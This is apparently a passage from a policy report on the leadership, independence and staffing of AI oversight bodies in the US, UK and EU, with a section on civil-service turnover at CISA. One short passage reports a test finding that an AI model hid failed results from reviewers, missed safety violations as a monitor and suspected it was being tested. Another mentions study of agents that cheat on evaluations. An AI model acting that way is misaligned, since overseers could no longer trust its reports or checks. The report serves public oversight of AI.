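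But the same line also suits American companies, because the government now publishes their Chinese competitors' weaknesses but not their own. The security argument also weakens once a company starts selling its model, since customers can then probe it. A general summary of the results also need not include instructions for an attacker.

Ted Budd, a Republican senator from North Carolina, made a moderate version of this case on 26 June. He supported the NSA's role and agreed that some findings were sensitive, but asked the White House to let the institute publish its research "to the extent possible", because outside researchers and companies build on it.

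An earlier removal is harder to justify on security grounds. In May the department took down the details of its new agreements with Google, Microsoft and xAI without explanation, soon after announcing them. Trump had not yet signed the June order, and a page describing who had agreed to testing would hardly help an attacker. The agreements seem to have survived, since Quartz still named all three companies in July among those whose unreleased models the institute tested.

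### The third name and the White House

The institute became the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI) in autumn 2026. "Super intelligence" is Trump's preferred term for AI. The change probably came around the end of September. NIST's *Super intelligence* (2017), a general page on the agency's AI work that has since been retitled, was last modified on 30 September 2026, the day after Trump hosted a meeting and lunch on AI at the White House.

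The effect of this renaming is easier to isolate than that of the 2025 one, which came with a new mission. In June 2025 NIST described the institute as industry's primary contact for work on "harnessing and securing the potential of commercial AI systems". The institute's current page has the same sentence with "SI" in place of "AI". The third name seems to have changed very little besides the vocabulary.

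The change in supervision was more serious. On 12 October The Information reported that the administration planned to move three senior officials from the institute to the White House, where they would report to Kratsios and Cairncross. A White House official said poor coordination with the Commerce Department had shown that the institute's leaders needed to be closer to where the administration makes its AI decisions. According to Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026), a senior Commerce official also said Lutnick had invited Kratsios and Cairncross six months earlier to co-manage the institute.

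On 8 November, the Associated Press described a looser arrangement. Two former officials, who asked for anonymity to protect current staff, said officials at the institute had recently been asked to report informally to a White House office. The story, which ABC News carried, does not say whether the three had physically moved. Officially, the institute was still part of NIST and Raman was in charge.

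The new arrangement adds nothing to the President's legal power, since a president can already give orders to the commerce secretary, who can give orders to NIST, but it does change who hears a test result first. Under the old arrangement, an unwelcome finding would go through scientific managers at NIST, who could defend the method before anyone in the White House saw the conclusion. Staff who report directly to the President's advisers have no managers in between to do this, and because the arrangement is informal, outsiders may never learn what instructions the staff receive.

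Supporters of the move think it could bring the institute more prominence and perhaps more money. Their case is helped by what happened in June 2026, when Lutnick imposed export controls on Anthropic, which led the company to take its Mythos and Fable models offline. The institute appears to have tested the technology a few days earlier, and Fall was briefed on what it could do, but Transformer concluded that the evaluations had little influence on the decision. Cabinet members and White House aides had more. Axios' *Inside the White House's AI power center* describes Fall as holding technical meetings in Washington while Lutnick discussed access to advanced models on the sidelines of the G7 summit. Testing protects nobody if decision-makers don't consult the testers, so staff could reasonably accept less distance from those decision-makers in return for being heard.

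An increase in funding is less certain, because Congress sets the institute's budget. Kratsios told Congress in January that the institute needed more money, but in November it was still receiving $10 million a year.

Critics fear that political appointees will alter or bury findings to please the technology industry. Caroline Siegel Singh of the Federation of American Scientists, a policy research group, told the Associated Press that nonpartisan or bipartisan experts should be setting policy on such powerful technology. The fear has a precedent, because the White House heavily edited the Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board's first annual report. A member of that board resigned in protest, but if an institute leaves most of its results unpublished, appointees could bury a finding without anyone outside noticing.

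Proximity may also cause confusion about who is in charge. Kratsios and Cairncross share informal supervision, while Raman and Lutnick keep formal supervision. In June, Cairncross was already in dispute with Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent over who should lead the response to powerful models. In October, Trump made Jay Clayton, the Director of National Intelligence, his AI czar to coordinate the whole government, and he has since set up a Super Intelligence Force.

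### Separating the causes

The changes of director explain little of what happened to the institute's work. It assessed Chinese models before Burns, under Fall and while Raman was acting director. The department announced the three new testing agreements less than two weeks after it confirmed Fall's selection, so staff had probably negotiated most of the terms before he arrived. Officials above Fall paused publishing. A stronger director might have resisted, but Fall had no tenure or independent board to protect him, and he had seen how quickly his predecessor left.

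White House control of the institute also seems to have begun earlier than the October reports suggest. If Lutnick did invite Kratsios and Cairncross to co-manage it around April, Cairncross already had a role in running it when he helped order the pause in June. Budd addressed his letter about publishing to those two men and only copied Lutnick, so he apparently knew they were the ones to ask. The White House also reportedly removed Burns in April. The later move of staff looks more like a consequence of this control than a cause of the pause.

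The June executive order may have the longest-lasting effect of all the changes. Lifting the pause would take one email, but Trump gave classified testing of models' hacking abilities to agencies with far more money and influence. Some officials complained to the Journal that he had assigned a new group work that the institute was already doing. The institute's mission covers only unclassified evaluations. If the NSA comes to hold the most important results, the institute could have less to publish even if it regains its freedom to publish. A later, more hopeful account in Transformer reported that the institute would play a "crucial" part in the voluntary standards that the White House was drafting.

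The 2025 mission changed the institute's priorities more than its technical methods. Several lines of work continued under all three of its names. In the Safety Institute's last months, its researchers were studying the security of AI agents, programs that carry out tasks on a user's behalf. In 2026 they asked for public comments on how to deploy agents securely and wrote about agents that cheat on evaluations. The institute continued pre-release testing with OpenAI and Anthropic and expanded it to companies that had avoided working closely with it under Biden, including xAI. It also continued to cooperate with its British counterpart.

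The institute even kept working on misuse after the word "safety" was dropped from its name. Under Biden it published two drafts of guidelines on preventing people from misusing AI models to cause serious harm. The uplift document now open for comment is about how to measure the same danger. This work was useful to Biden's officials, who worried about catastrophic accidents and misuse, and to Trump's, who worry about China and cyberattacks. Its usefulness to both probably did more to keep it going than any rule about who could dismiss the director.

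## The UK AI Security Institute and the EU AI Office

The UK AI Security Institute has no more legal protection than its American counterpart. It has no statute, its director has no guaranteed term, and ministers can rename it, move it or close it without a vote in Parliament. Between September 2025 and September 2026, its director changed twice, its chief scientist decided to leave, its chief technology officer gave up the full-time job, and the government abolished its parent department. The institute still kept growing. In November 2026, its leaders warned the Prime Minister, in a letter he then published, that AI could advance faster than people's ability to control it.

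The EU AI Office, by contrast, kept its first head through 2025, while the European Commission changed the policy around it.

### Changes at the top of the UK institute

Rishi Sunak, then the Conservative prime minister, launched the institute in November 2023. It grew out of a taskforce he had created that summer under Ian Hogarth, a technology investor, who became the institute's chair. Published accounts conflict on whether and when Hogarth stepped down. The Cabinet Office's *Dr Jade Leung appointed Vice-Chair of the AI Security Institute* (2026) does not mention a chair.

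Oliver Ilott, the founding director, ran the institute day to day. Around September 2025 he became interim director general for AI at its parent department, the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT). Adam Beaumont, a former chief AI officer at the intelligence agency GCHQ, took over the institute as interim director, according to Transformer's *UK AISI hires ex-GCHQ AI chief as interim director*. The institute confirmed the change only after a reporter asked about it.

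UKTN's *AI Security Institute adds new executives to top team* reported that Beaumont returned to GCHQ in August 2026 and Henry de Zoete took over. De Zoete had been Sunak's AI adviser and had helped set up the institute. Nate Burnikell, a civil servant from DSIT, joined as chief strategy officer, though the institute now calls both men its directors.

The institute's two best-known technical leaders stepped back around the same time. Geoffrey Irving, the chief scientist, officially joined from Google DeepMind in April 2024. By June 2026 he had announced, in *Reflections on AISI*, that he would soon move back to California for family reasons and start a nonprofit research organisation. Jade Leung was chief technology officer and, from August 2025, also the Prime Minister's AI adviser. She left both full-time jobs at the end of September 2026 because of what the Cabinet Office called "personal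 circumstances", and became the institute's vice-chair.

There is no public sign that any of these people were forced out. Although officials often give family or personal reasons to hide a quarrel, Irving and Leung both stayed on as advisers, which would be unusual after a serious one.

| Director | Prime minister and parent department | Some of the institute's work |
|---|---|---|
| Oliver Ilott, to about September 2025 | Sunak, then Keir Starmer; DSIT | Published its approach to testing models (February 2024); announced a San Francisco office (May 2024); created a criminal misuse team (February 2025) |
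| Adam Beaumont (interim), to August 2026 | Starmer, then Andy Burnham; DSIT, then the Cabinet Office | Funded 60 projects on AI alignment (February 2026); reported on whether AI will become harder to oversee (May 2026) |
| Henry de Zoete, from August 2026 | Burnham; Cabinet Office | Proposed best practice for AI developers (October 2026); wrote to the Prime Minister (November 2026) |

The AI Security Institute's blog has no obvious gap in posts around Beaumont's interim year. In three weeks of May and June 2026, the institute published the oversight report, a study of how fast AI's hacking abilities were growing, an agreement with its Australian counterpart and a test of how AI systems respond when users probe their identity. Counting publications by director would prove little, though, because research published under one director often began under another.

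### A new name but no new powers

Peter Kyle, the science secretary in Starmer's Labour government, renamed the AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute in February 2025, four months before "safety" was removed from the American institute's name. In a statement reproduced in UK Parliament's *AI Security Institute* (2025), he said that the new name better reflected "the priorities they have always focussed on". He added that the institute's work did not centre on freedom of speech or on deciding what counts as bias.

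Kyle's account of the institute's past was not quite right. When Sunak's government launched the institute, it promised to examine all the risks of AI, from social harms such as bias and misinformation to humanity losing control. Kyle was narrowing the work on social harms but presented the change as a clarification. He also announced a criminal misuse team, which would study problems such as fraud and child sexual abuse jointly with the Home Office, and a partnership with the Ministry of Defence's research laboratory.

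The AI Now Institute's *AI Now Statement on the UK AI Safety Institute Transition* interpreted the defence partnership as a turn towards using advanced AI in the military and security services. The appointment of a director from GCHQ seven months later fits that reading. Yet the AI Security Institute kept studying whether AI systems might escape human control, one of the parts of its original remit furthest from ordinary police work. Its fund for research on alignment, the problem of making AI systems do what their developers intend, reached £27 million by February 2026 with money from outside partners, according to a post by the institute. So the renaming added work on crime and removed little of the institute's existing work, whereas the renaming of its US counterpart came with a new mission.

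Kyle had also planned to give the institute more independence. Late in 2024 he said the government would legislate to make AI companies' voluntary testing commitments binding and to turn the institute into an arm's-length body, at some distance from ministers. The plan faded over the following year. In March 2025 the junior minister Feryal Clark, asked about regulatory powers for the institute, still spoke of an ambition to legislate, according to Parallel Parliament's *Artificial Intelligence* (2025). In July an MP asked whether the government would give the institute statutory powers. Clark's reply, in Parallel Parliament's *AI Security Institute* (2025), did not mention the institute and said that "most AI systems should be regulated at the point of use" by existing regulators. Baroness Lloyd of Effra repeated this to the House of Lords in October when a member asked about binding regulatory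 functions, Parallel Parliament recorded.

The answer leaves out the harder case of general models. A medicines regulator can judge an AI tool that reads scans, but no existing British regulator is responsible for checking whether a general model can help someone make a pathogen. That is the institute's job, and companies take part voluntarily. The institute has accepted this arrangement under its new directors. In its paper *Towards technical best practice for frontier AI development*, published on 12 October 2026, it said it did not wish "to mandate requirements for frontier developers" and offered its expertise to an industry-wide effort on standards.

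### From the science department to the Cabinet Office

Andy Burnham replaced Starmer in July 2026 and abolished DSIT within days. Responsibility for the institute moved to the Cabinet Office, which coordinates the rest of the government, according to *Machinery of Government changes*, a government fact sheet of 22 July. The same day, Burnham created an Office for the Prime Minister and Cabinet, which combines 10 Downing Street with the parts of the Cabinet Office that serve him most directly, and put a new AI Taskforce inside it. These changes moved the institute closer to the Prime Minister but did not make it part of his personal staff.

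Four months later, the institute's website still had an outdated footer placing it in DSIT, including on the page carrying de Zoete and Burnikell's *Letter to Prime Minister Andy Burnham from AI Security Institute* (2026). The fact sheet is better evidence of which department the institute belongs to.

Specialists on government disliked the reorganisation. In *Burnham's First Week Redraws the Map of UK Tech Governance*, Ball (2026) reports that a consultant who works with the government expected to get nothing done before September or October while officials found out who they worked for. Dunlop, in *Demolishing DSIT risks losing focus, expertise and coordination*, a comment for the Institute for Government, argues that breaking up a department takes money and attention, and that DSIT had only just recovered from being set up. She also objects that the responsibilities of Kanishka Narayan,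 the AI minister, are now split between two departments.

The disruption affected the institute less than most of DSIT. The institute moved as a whole, Narayan kept his job and gained the right to attend Cabinet, and in August the government chose Ilott, the institute's founding director, to lead the AI Taskforce, according to Civil Service World's *Director general appointed to lead AI Taskforce* (2026). The appointment put him in the Prime Minister's office three weeks after his department was abolished.

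The American institute's officials also moved closer to their head of government in 2026, and the worry that political advisers will shape the results applies in both countries. But the British government published its new arrangement instead of leaving it to leak, so Parliament knows which ministers to question.

### The letter of 29 November 2026

On 29 November 2026 the AI Security Institute sent Burnham a four-page letter (AI Security Institute 2026). He read two passages aloud to a committee of MPs the next day, and his office published the full text that afternoon. In the letter, De Zoete and Burnikell wrote that AI companies were using AI to build their next models and that this was speeding up development. They began the passage that drew most attention with "We believe, though remain highly uncertain", and went on to warn that AI capabilities could outrun people's ability to oversee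 and control them, with potentially significant harm. The Labour MP Liam Byrne posted a transcript that quotes this passage.

The letter was more cautious than some of the coverage. The Straits Times' *Britain’s Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action* (2026), a Reuters report, attributes to the institute the statement that AI able to improve itself without people "has come a lot closer in recent months". The transcript in Byrne's *Today’s AI debate with Andy Burnham* (2026) shows that Burnham said this himself, between the two quotations. De Zoete and Burnikell had called that prospect highly uncertain. The Prime Minister went further than his scientists, and anyone can see the difference because he published the letter.

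Faisal (2026), in *UK Warns AI Is Outpacing Human Oversight*, an article on a small technology news site, reports the institute's findings on GPT-6.2 Astra, which OpenAI had released about two weeks earlier. The model hid failed results from reviewers. It missed known safety violations in 19% of the transcripts it checked, and in 51% when it could also see a model's written reasoning. In 85% of runs, it suspected that someone was testing it. The American institute seems to have stopped publishing such results, so the public was learning about a flagship American product from a British body.

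All this is good evidence that the institute's leaders are independent enough to give a prime minister bad news and to criticise a company whose cooperation they need. It is weaker evidence that they can embarrass the government, because Burnham asked them to publish and the warning supported a plan he had already made. He wants the G20 countries to agree a "Manchester Compact" on AI safety during Britain's presidency in 2027. According to the Prime Minister's Office's *We need to draw a line in the sand* (2026), the institute will publish proposed international standards before the G20 meets in Miami.

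The May 2026 report on oversight is a better test, because the institute published it under Starmer, who was promoting AI mainly as a source of economic growth. The report said that humans may lose the ability to check what AI systems are doing, which did little to help him make that case. A harder test would be a finding that a model the government had bought, or an AI company it was courting for investment, was unsafe, but no such case is public. If a later prime minister wanted to withhold a similar report, the institute would have no legal right to release it.

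### Why the UK institute kept going

Funding is the most obvious explanation. Sunak's government committed £100 million to the original taskforce before it had published anything. By 2025 the institute had about £66 million a year and more than 100 technical staff, whereas the American institute received $10 million. A body of that size can lose its chief scientist and still have people who know how to run the tests. Irving wrote of a "deep bench" of talent, though he was recruiting for his replacement at the time.

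Still, the generous funding itself needs explaining, since ministers of two parties chose to continue it. The institute has also never had a year of tight funding, so nobody knows how it would cope with one. The American institute kept assessing Chinese models and writing guidance with a small fraction of the British institute's funding, which suggests that funding affects how much a testing body does more than whether it survives. The government's November 2026 Budget added £500 million, but only part of that can go to the institute because the money also covers cyber defences and protection for schools, hospitals and councils, as well as testing advanced AI.

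The institute can add a technical allowance to civil service salaries, which helped it hire. The allowance has brought some researchers' pay to around £145,000, far above the usual rate for their grade but far below what AI companies offer. This probably explains why the institute had people who could step into senior roles. It does little to explain the leadership changes, since Leung and Irving gave personal reasons for leaving and Ilott left for a promotion.

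Neither Beaumont nor de Zoete came up through the institute's staff, so internal promotion explains less than one might expect. Britain was better at keeping the people who left available to consult. Ilott went on to oversee AI policy from the department above the institute, Leung became vice-chair and security adviser to the AI Taskforce, and Irving remained an adviser. De Zoete was returning to an organisation he had helped to found. A new director can therefore consult almost anyone who made the early decisions. At the American institute, Burns and Fall left too soon to have much to hand over.

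Cross-party support did more. Rishi Sunak, a Conservative prime minister, founded the institute, and his Labour successor kept both it and its director, Ilott, after winning the 2024 election. Burnham then put a man who had worked for Sunak in charge, and on 30 November he told MPs that the institute's existence was "credit to Rishi Sunak". Civil service rules made this continuity easier. British officials below ministers are normally chosen on merit and expected to serve whichever party wins, so it was unremarkable that Ilott stayed in 2024, whereas a new American president routinely replaces thousands of officials.

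Being founded by a respected former prime minister does not protect a British public body from closure. Sunak created DSIT in the same year as the institute, and business and scientists welcomed it, but Burnham closed the department in his first week. Burnham kept the institute because cyberattacks were increasing and he needed people who could tell him what the newest models could do. Irving, speaking from inside the institute, says its results earned it more freedom to operate in its own way, and that freedom produced more results.

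The institute has also made few enemies, perhaps because it has no powers. Companies fought California's rules on automated decisions, but they have had little reason to campaign against a laboratory that cannot order them to do anything. That could change if Burnham gets independent experts the ability to check whether developers are managing their risks, which is one of his four principles for the G20. He told MPs that these experts might be embedded within the companies. Giving inspectors a right of entry would require a statute, and their director would need protection from removal, which the institute has so far managed without.

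The UK AI Security Institute has not yet faced anything like the change the American institute went through in January 2025. Britain has had one change of governing party since 2023, between two parties that held similar views on AI. I expect the institute to do well under any prime minister who wants its advice, but its record provides almost no evidence of how it would fare under one who does not.

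### The EU AI Office

The EU AI Office is part of the European Commission, not a separate agency. The Commission created it by a decision of January 2024, inside the directorate-general that handles digital policy, and the AI Act defines it as a function of the Commission. Any task the Act gives the Office is legally a task for the Commission.

Unlike the British and American institutes, the Office has a law to enforce. The Act requires companies to document the general-purpose AI models they build, such as those behind chatbots, and to assess and reduce serious risks from the most powerful ones. Under the Act's timetable, the Commission has been able since August 2026 to demand documents, evaluate models itself, order changes and fine a company up to 3% of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The Office's staff do this work, but the commissioners, who are politicians,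 are responsible for the decisions.

The EU AI Office's first head, Lucilla Sioli, was a long-serving Commission official who already ran the directorate for AI and digital industry. In June 2024 the Commission reorganised that directorate into the AI Office and left her in charge. She was still there at the end of 2025, although Thierry Breton, the commissioner above her, had resigned in September 2024 and Henna Virkkunen had taken over the digital portfolio that December.

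EU staff rules protect Sioli's employment much better than her post. The Commission appoints its own directors and can transfer one to another job of the same grade "in the interest of the service", without alleging any fault. It normally expects senior managers to change posts after several years. Dismissing a permanent official requires a formal procedure for misconduct or incompetence. A director who displeases a commissioner is therefore unlikely to be dismissed but could easily be transferred. The heads of national privacy authorities, by contrast, have a right to serve out their terms in the same job.

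The Office came fairly close to its staffing plan. The Commission said in 2024 that the Office would employ 140 people, and by 2025 it had more than 125. These totals somewhat overstate its capacity for oversight, because many of the staff came with the old directorate and several units work on research funding, robotics and promoting the use of AI. Only some of the staff supervise models, and fewer can test them. The plan also included a lead scientific adviser, but that post stayed empty for at least the first year. The Office's initial budget was about €46.5 million, which the Commission moved from existing programmes. Although the Office has legal powers over the same companies as the UK institute works with, this is only about three-fifths of what the institute receives in a single year.

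EU policy changed even though the AI Office kept the same director. In February 2025 the Commission announced that it would withdraw a proposed law on liability for harm caused by AI. The code of practice explaining how model developers could comply with the Act was due in May and came out in July, after heavy lobbying. In November the Commission proposed to postpone the Act's rules for high-risk systems, such as software that screens job applicants, and to give the Office more authority over AI products built on a company's own model. Sioli's superiors wanted a lighter law with a stronger central supervisor, and they could pursue it without replacing her.

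There is a decent case for this design. Building the Office from an existing directorate gave it experienced staff on its first day. The Commission enforces competition law in the same way, and companies can challenge its decisions in court. The objection is that the Commission also promotes the European AI industry and negotiates trade with Washington, so a fine on an American developer will never be a purely technical matter. The Act provides for one outside body, a panel of independent scientists, which can formally alert the Office to a model that poses a serious risk but cannot make the Commission act on the alert.

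The Office's best protection is the Act. The Commission can reassign the director or merge the Office into another department, but it cannot drop the duty to supervise these models unless the European Parliament and the member states agree to change the law. Neither the British nor the American institute has comparable protection.

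## Loss of technical staff

The AI Act obliges the European Commission to supervise AI models, which requires staff at the AI Office who know how to test them. An oversight body can change direction when its engineers, economists and lawyers leave, even if its leader, statute and legal powers stay the same.

Unfinished rules are especially vulnerable when technical staff leave, because the people who draft a rule know why they rejected the alternatives and which objections a court might take seriously, and they write little of this down. Their replacements have to read the whole file before they can defend the draft, so a depleted team may narrow it or delay it. The body also carries out fewer inspections, since each one takes trained staff many hours and statutes often let the body decide how many to do. It also comes to rely more on the firms it oversees. If it can no longer run its own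 tests, it has to use the company's results and perhaps ask the company to explain them.

### Four reasons specialists leave

Better pay in industry steadily draws technical staff away. In a 2014 survey of senior US civil servants, 36% said someone had approached them about a private-sector job in the past year (Doherty, Lewis and Limbocker, *Executive Control and Turnover in the Senior Executive Service*). Staff are also less likely to leave when jobs are scarce. *Elections, Ideology, and Turnover in the U.S. Federal Government* (Bolton, de Figueiredo and Lewis, 2016) found that when a state's unemployment rate was one percentage point higher, the share of federal employees there who left in a year was usually 0.1 to 0.3 points lower. The pull of industry is much stronger for AI specialists, since even the UK institute, with its special allowance, pays far less than AI companies. Staff who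 mainly know the agency's own procedures have less to gain by leaving, because few other employers will pay for that knowledge, so a body can keep them while losing its technical experts.

Layoffs often start with recent hires, who have the fewest rights, so a young body such as the US AI institute is the most exposed. At the consumer bureau, layoff notices went to nearly everyone.

Other people resign because they dislike the body's new mission, or because new leaders have stopped consulting them. These departures cluster around elections and are most common among senior staff. Some leave before the new administration has changed anything.

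Secondments, which are loans of staff from another employer, expire. Under the US Intergovernmental Personnel Act, an agency can borrow a university researcher for up to two years and extend the loan for two more. The European Commission borrows national officials on similar terms, normally for at most four years. Managers know the end dates in advance, but a body that staffs itself with secondees in its first year may lose them all within a few months of each other.

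One departure can have several causes, since an engineer who distrusts the new mission is more likely to respond to a recruiter. Distinguishing between the causes still matters for preventing departures because a pay rise, for example, does not keep a secondee whose term has ended.

### How quickly a team turns over

Suppose a share *q* of the staff leaves each year. The share of the original group still there after *t* years is then (1 − *q*)^*t*. For a team of 100:

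| Years | Original staff left at 10% a year | Original staff left at 30% a year |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 90 | 70 |
| 2 | 81 | 49 |
| 3 | 73 | 34 |
| 5 | 59 | 17 |

If the body replaces everyone who leaves, it has 100 employees throughout, and its headcount reveals nothing about the difference between the two columns.

Suppose five of the 100 begin writing a rule that takes three years. If 10% of staff leave each year, three or four of the five should still be there when it is finished, and the chance that all five have left is about one in 700. If 30% leave each year, one or two should remain. The chance that all five are still there is then about one in 200, and the chance that none is left is about one in eight. If none is left, the body has to defend the rule in court without anyone who began the work.

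The formula assumes that everyone is equally likely to leave and that people decide independently, but neither is quite true. Newcomers usually leave faster than veterans, so losses among the original group tend to slow over time. But layoffs can remove a whole unit at once, which makes losing all five drafters far more likely than the formula implies.

### The Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency

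Congress created the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) in November 2018 as part of the Department of Homeland Security. It protects civilian federal networks and helps the owners of power grids, hospitals and water systems defend theirs. It has few powers over those owners, so it mainly offers them its staff's expertise.

President Trump dismissed Christopher Krebs, CISA's first director, by tweet on 17 November 2020, two years after the agency was founded. Krebs had set up a web page to rebut false rumours about the 2020 election, and CISA had published a statement from election officials calling the election the most secure in American history. The director serves at will, so Krebs had no legal claim to the post. His deputy also left, and Brandon Wales, a career official, took over.

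The specialists stayed, and CISA kept working. Less than four weeks after the dismissal, it ordered federal agencies to disconnect SolarWinds network software, which Russian hackers had compromised. But this is weak evidence of what happens when an agency's head leaves, because Trump had only nine weeks left in office to redirect CISA.

The losses of 2025 were much larger. CISA had about 3,300 employees in January 2025 and 2,389 that December, MeriTalk reported. By August 2026 it had about 2,200, a third fewer than in January 2025, according to Nextgov/FCW's *House Democrats ask GAO to review CISA workforce cuts* (2026). At least 998 people had quit, been laid off or been transferred, including 65 forced to move to other agencies, according to an internal report that Cybersecurity Dive obtained in January 2026.

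Madhu Gottumukkala, then CISA's acting director, told a House committee that the agency's attrition rate in 2025 was about 7.5%, compared with 9.25% across the government. That would be roughly 250 people, a quarter of the number in the agency's own report. Both percentages probably leave out people who were laid off or took incentives to resign. GAO's *Federal Agency Workforce Changes* (2026) counted nearly 378,000 departures across the government in 2025, about one employee in six.

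The cuts removed people who would be hard for CISA to replace. Broadband Breakfast's *One Year After DOGE Cuts, Cybersecurity Agency Struggles Over Staffing* reports that they included probationary members of the agency's red team, who test defences by attacking them. The administration also forced out nearly all senior career officials, according to *Trump's Chaotic AI and Cybersecurity Policy* (2026), a critical analysis by the Brennan Center, a legal policy institute. Wales was one such official when he kept the agency running in 2020.

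Some of the cuts were meant to change CISA's direction. Republicans had complained for years that its work against online misinformation suppressed conservative speech, and in 2025 the agency froze its election security programme and eliminated the team. Gottumukkala said that CISA had dropped activities outside its core mission and still offered states its election security services. An elected government may reasonably end work it campaigned against, but that argument doesn't apply to the red team or to the closed offices that had managed CISA's partnerships with states, companies and foreign allies.

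He also said the agency needed "a more capable and skilled" workforce, not a larger one. He pointed out that in 2025 CISA had helped more than 4,000 victims of cyberattacks and triaged more than 30,000 incidents. Without the same figures for earlier years, it is impossible to tell whether these numbers rose or fell. Asked whether CISA had analysed its staffing needs, he replied that it measured capability by outcomes. In August 2026, House Democrats asked GAO to examine how the cuts had affected CISA's services, writing that "little is known" about this (Office of Rep. Walkinshaw (2026)).

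### A late rule and an empty post

CISA's most important unfinished rule would make it depend less on companies' voluntary cooperation. A March 2022 law required the agency to make operators of critical infrastructure report serious cyber incidents within 72 hours and ransom payments within 24. CISA had two years to propose a rule and another 18 months to finish it, according to a law firm's alert, *CISA Reopens Comment Opportunity on Cyber Incident Reporting Requirements* (2026). It published the proposal in April 2024 and missed the October 2025 deadline for the final rule. The final text went to the White House on 1 October 2026 and was still there on 10 November, according to Mascellino's *CISA Expands Incident Reporting Form While CIRCIA Mandate Waits* (2026).

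If 10% of staff left each year for the first three years and a third of the rest then left, about half of those at CISA when the law passed would still be there. The loss of staff may have delayed the incident reporting rule by months, but nobody has shown that it did, and the delay has other plausible causes. Businesses found the proposed rule too broad, and the new administration wanted to revise it with their help. Nextgov/FCW's *CISA expects to finalize key cyber reporting rule by September* (2026) reports that a lapse in the department's funding in spring 2026 also held up meetings with businesses. Until the rule takes effect, only civilian federal agencies have to report incidents to CISA, and it learns about attacks on others mostly from victims who choose to report them.

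CISA has had no Senate-confirmed director since Jen Easterly left in January 2025. Trump's first nominee, Sean Plankey, withdrew in 2026 after months without a vote, and Nick Andersen has been acting director since February. Homeland Security Secretary Markwayne Mullin told Congress in June that rebuilding the workforce would take about a year from the confirmation of a director, so further delay in confirming one could also prolong the staff shortage.

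Some hiring has gone ahead without one. Andersen plans to recruit about 330 people, and in September the agency was preparing to hire roughly 250 (Geller, 2026, *CISA is on the verge of filling hundreds of critical vacancies*). Even if all 330 arrive and nobody else leaves, CISA will have about 770 fewer employees than in January 2025. The administration's 2027 budget proposal would eliminate nearly 900 more positions, so recruits have reason to wonder how long their jobs will last.

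On 9 November 2026 Trump nominated Michael LoSapio, the security chief of the software company Palantir. At his hearing ten days later, LoSapio promised senators an analysis of the gaps the cuts had left (Matishak, 2026, *CISA nominee LoSapio vows to bolster cyber defenses*). He declined to say who had won the 2020 election and denied that the Capitol had been attacked on 6 January 2021. Senators Ron Wyden, a Democrat, and Thom Tillis, a Republican, then planned holds, which are objections that slow a confirmation (DiMolfetta, 2026, *Wyden, Tillis plan holds on Trump’s CISA nominee after Jan. 6 remarks*). Democrats take control of the Senate in January.

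CISA's duties have grown in the meantime. Trump's June 2026 AI order gave it a share of classified model testing but, as the Brennan Center noted, did not specify who would staff the work.

### What studies of turnover found

Bolton and colleagues used the personnel records of 3.5 million federal employees from 1988 to 2011, excluding political appointees and employees of the military departments. They compared departures from year to year, adjusting for age, length of service, occupation and agency. In an average year, 6.2% of employees left. The rate was 4.4% in grades 13 to 15, which include many experienced specialists, and 8.0% in the Senior Executive Service, the top career managers.

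Elections mainly affected the top managers. In a president's first year, their departure rate rose from 7.7% to 9.3%, or about 110 extra departures among 7,000 people. The rate in grades 13 to 15 fell by 0.4 points, perhaps because people stayed to compete for the vacancies above them. Elections had the largest effect on top managers in agencies whose mission clashed with the president's ideology and was low on his agenda. Over three years that included a transition, an estimated 25.9% of these managers left, compared with 19.8% in the most favourable conditions.

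In *Ideology and Performance in Public Organizations*, Spenkuch, Teso and Xu matched personnel records from 1997 to 2019 with voter registrations and found no political cycles in the civil service. The two results are compatible because an extra 110 managers would hardly show up in a workforce of millions.

These records come from large agencies in years when presidents mostly left career staff alone, so they describe what happens without a purge and are a poor guide to 2025. At the Federal Emergency Management Agency, CISA's sister agency, 58 senior executives out of fewer than 100 had left by January 2026, according to ASIS International's *FEMA Workforce Reductions Affected Emergency Response Capacity, GAO Finds*. The finding on grades 13 to 15 is the useful part for a small AI institute. Specialists at those grades do not normally leave just because the president changes, so if many leave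 at once, layoffs or outside offers are more likely explanations than politics alone.

Doherty and colleagues studied individual beliefs by matching answers to the 2014 survey with personnel records. They followed 821 senior executives from March 2015 to July 2017, 285 of whom left. Before the 2016 election, an executive's ideology made no clear difference to whether they left. In the first six months of Trump's presidency, they estimate that 15% of liberals and 6% of conservatives left. Executives with the widest responsibilities also left more often than those with the narrowest (15% compared with 5%), though the statistical evidence for this is weaker. Some liberals left between the election and the inauguration, so the new president gained vacancies without having to force anyone out.

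The study covers one unusual transition, and only 26% of the executives surveyed responded. Still, its finding about wide responsibilities may apply more strongly to a small technical body, where one person often designs the tests, runs them and deals with the companies. Executives at regulatory commissions were not clearly more or less likely to leave than other executives, which suggests that protecting commissioners does little to keep their staff.

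The best evidence that turnover harms a public body's work comes from Brazilian municipalities. *Political Turnover, Bureaucratic Turnover, and the Quality of Public Services* (Akhtari, Moreira and Trucco, 2022) compared municipalities where a new party narrowly won the mayor's office with ones where it narrowly lost. Such places are otherwise much alike, so later differences probably result from the change of party. An earlier version, *Political Turnover and Bureaucratic Disruption* (Akhtari, Moreira and Trucco), found that the share of new employees was 11 percentage points higher under a new party. Test scores in municipal schools were 0.05 to 0.08 standard deviations lower. Local schools that the municipality did not run showed no such effect. *Political Turnover Negatively Affects the Quality of Public Services* (Gallegos, 2023) reproduced the main result.

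That is a small effect, and some of it may come from changes in education policy instead of the loss of staff. Toral (2024) argues in *Turnover* that governments that lose an election also reshuffle staff before they leave, so new mayors are not the only source of disruption. We can infer little about an AI institute from the size of the effect. The few people who can test a model for dangerous biological knowledge are harder to replace than teachers, which would make the harm greater. But an institute that hires for skill should get better replacements than a mayor who rewards supporters.

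### Weaker civil-service protection

American law has long protected most career employees from the turnover that Brazilian municipalities experience. After probation, they can lose their jobs only for poor performance or misconduct, or through a formal reduction in staff, and they can usually appeal. Two changes have weakened these protections.

In January 2025 Trump revived a plan from the end of his first term to remove protections against dismissal from career staff who influence policy. The Office of Personnel Management completed the rule in February 2026 and expected it to cover about 50,000 positions, roughly 2% of the federal workforce. Employees in these positions serve more or less at will. Supporters say it is too hard for managers to dismiss poor performers and that officials who shape policy should answer to elected leaders. As with agency heads, the argument about answering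 to elected leaders is weaker for people who only take measurements, but the rule might cover a scientist who also writes guidance for companies.

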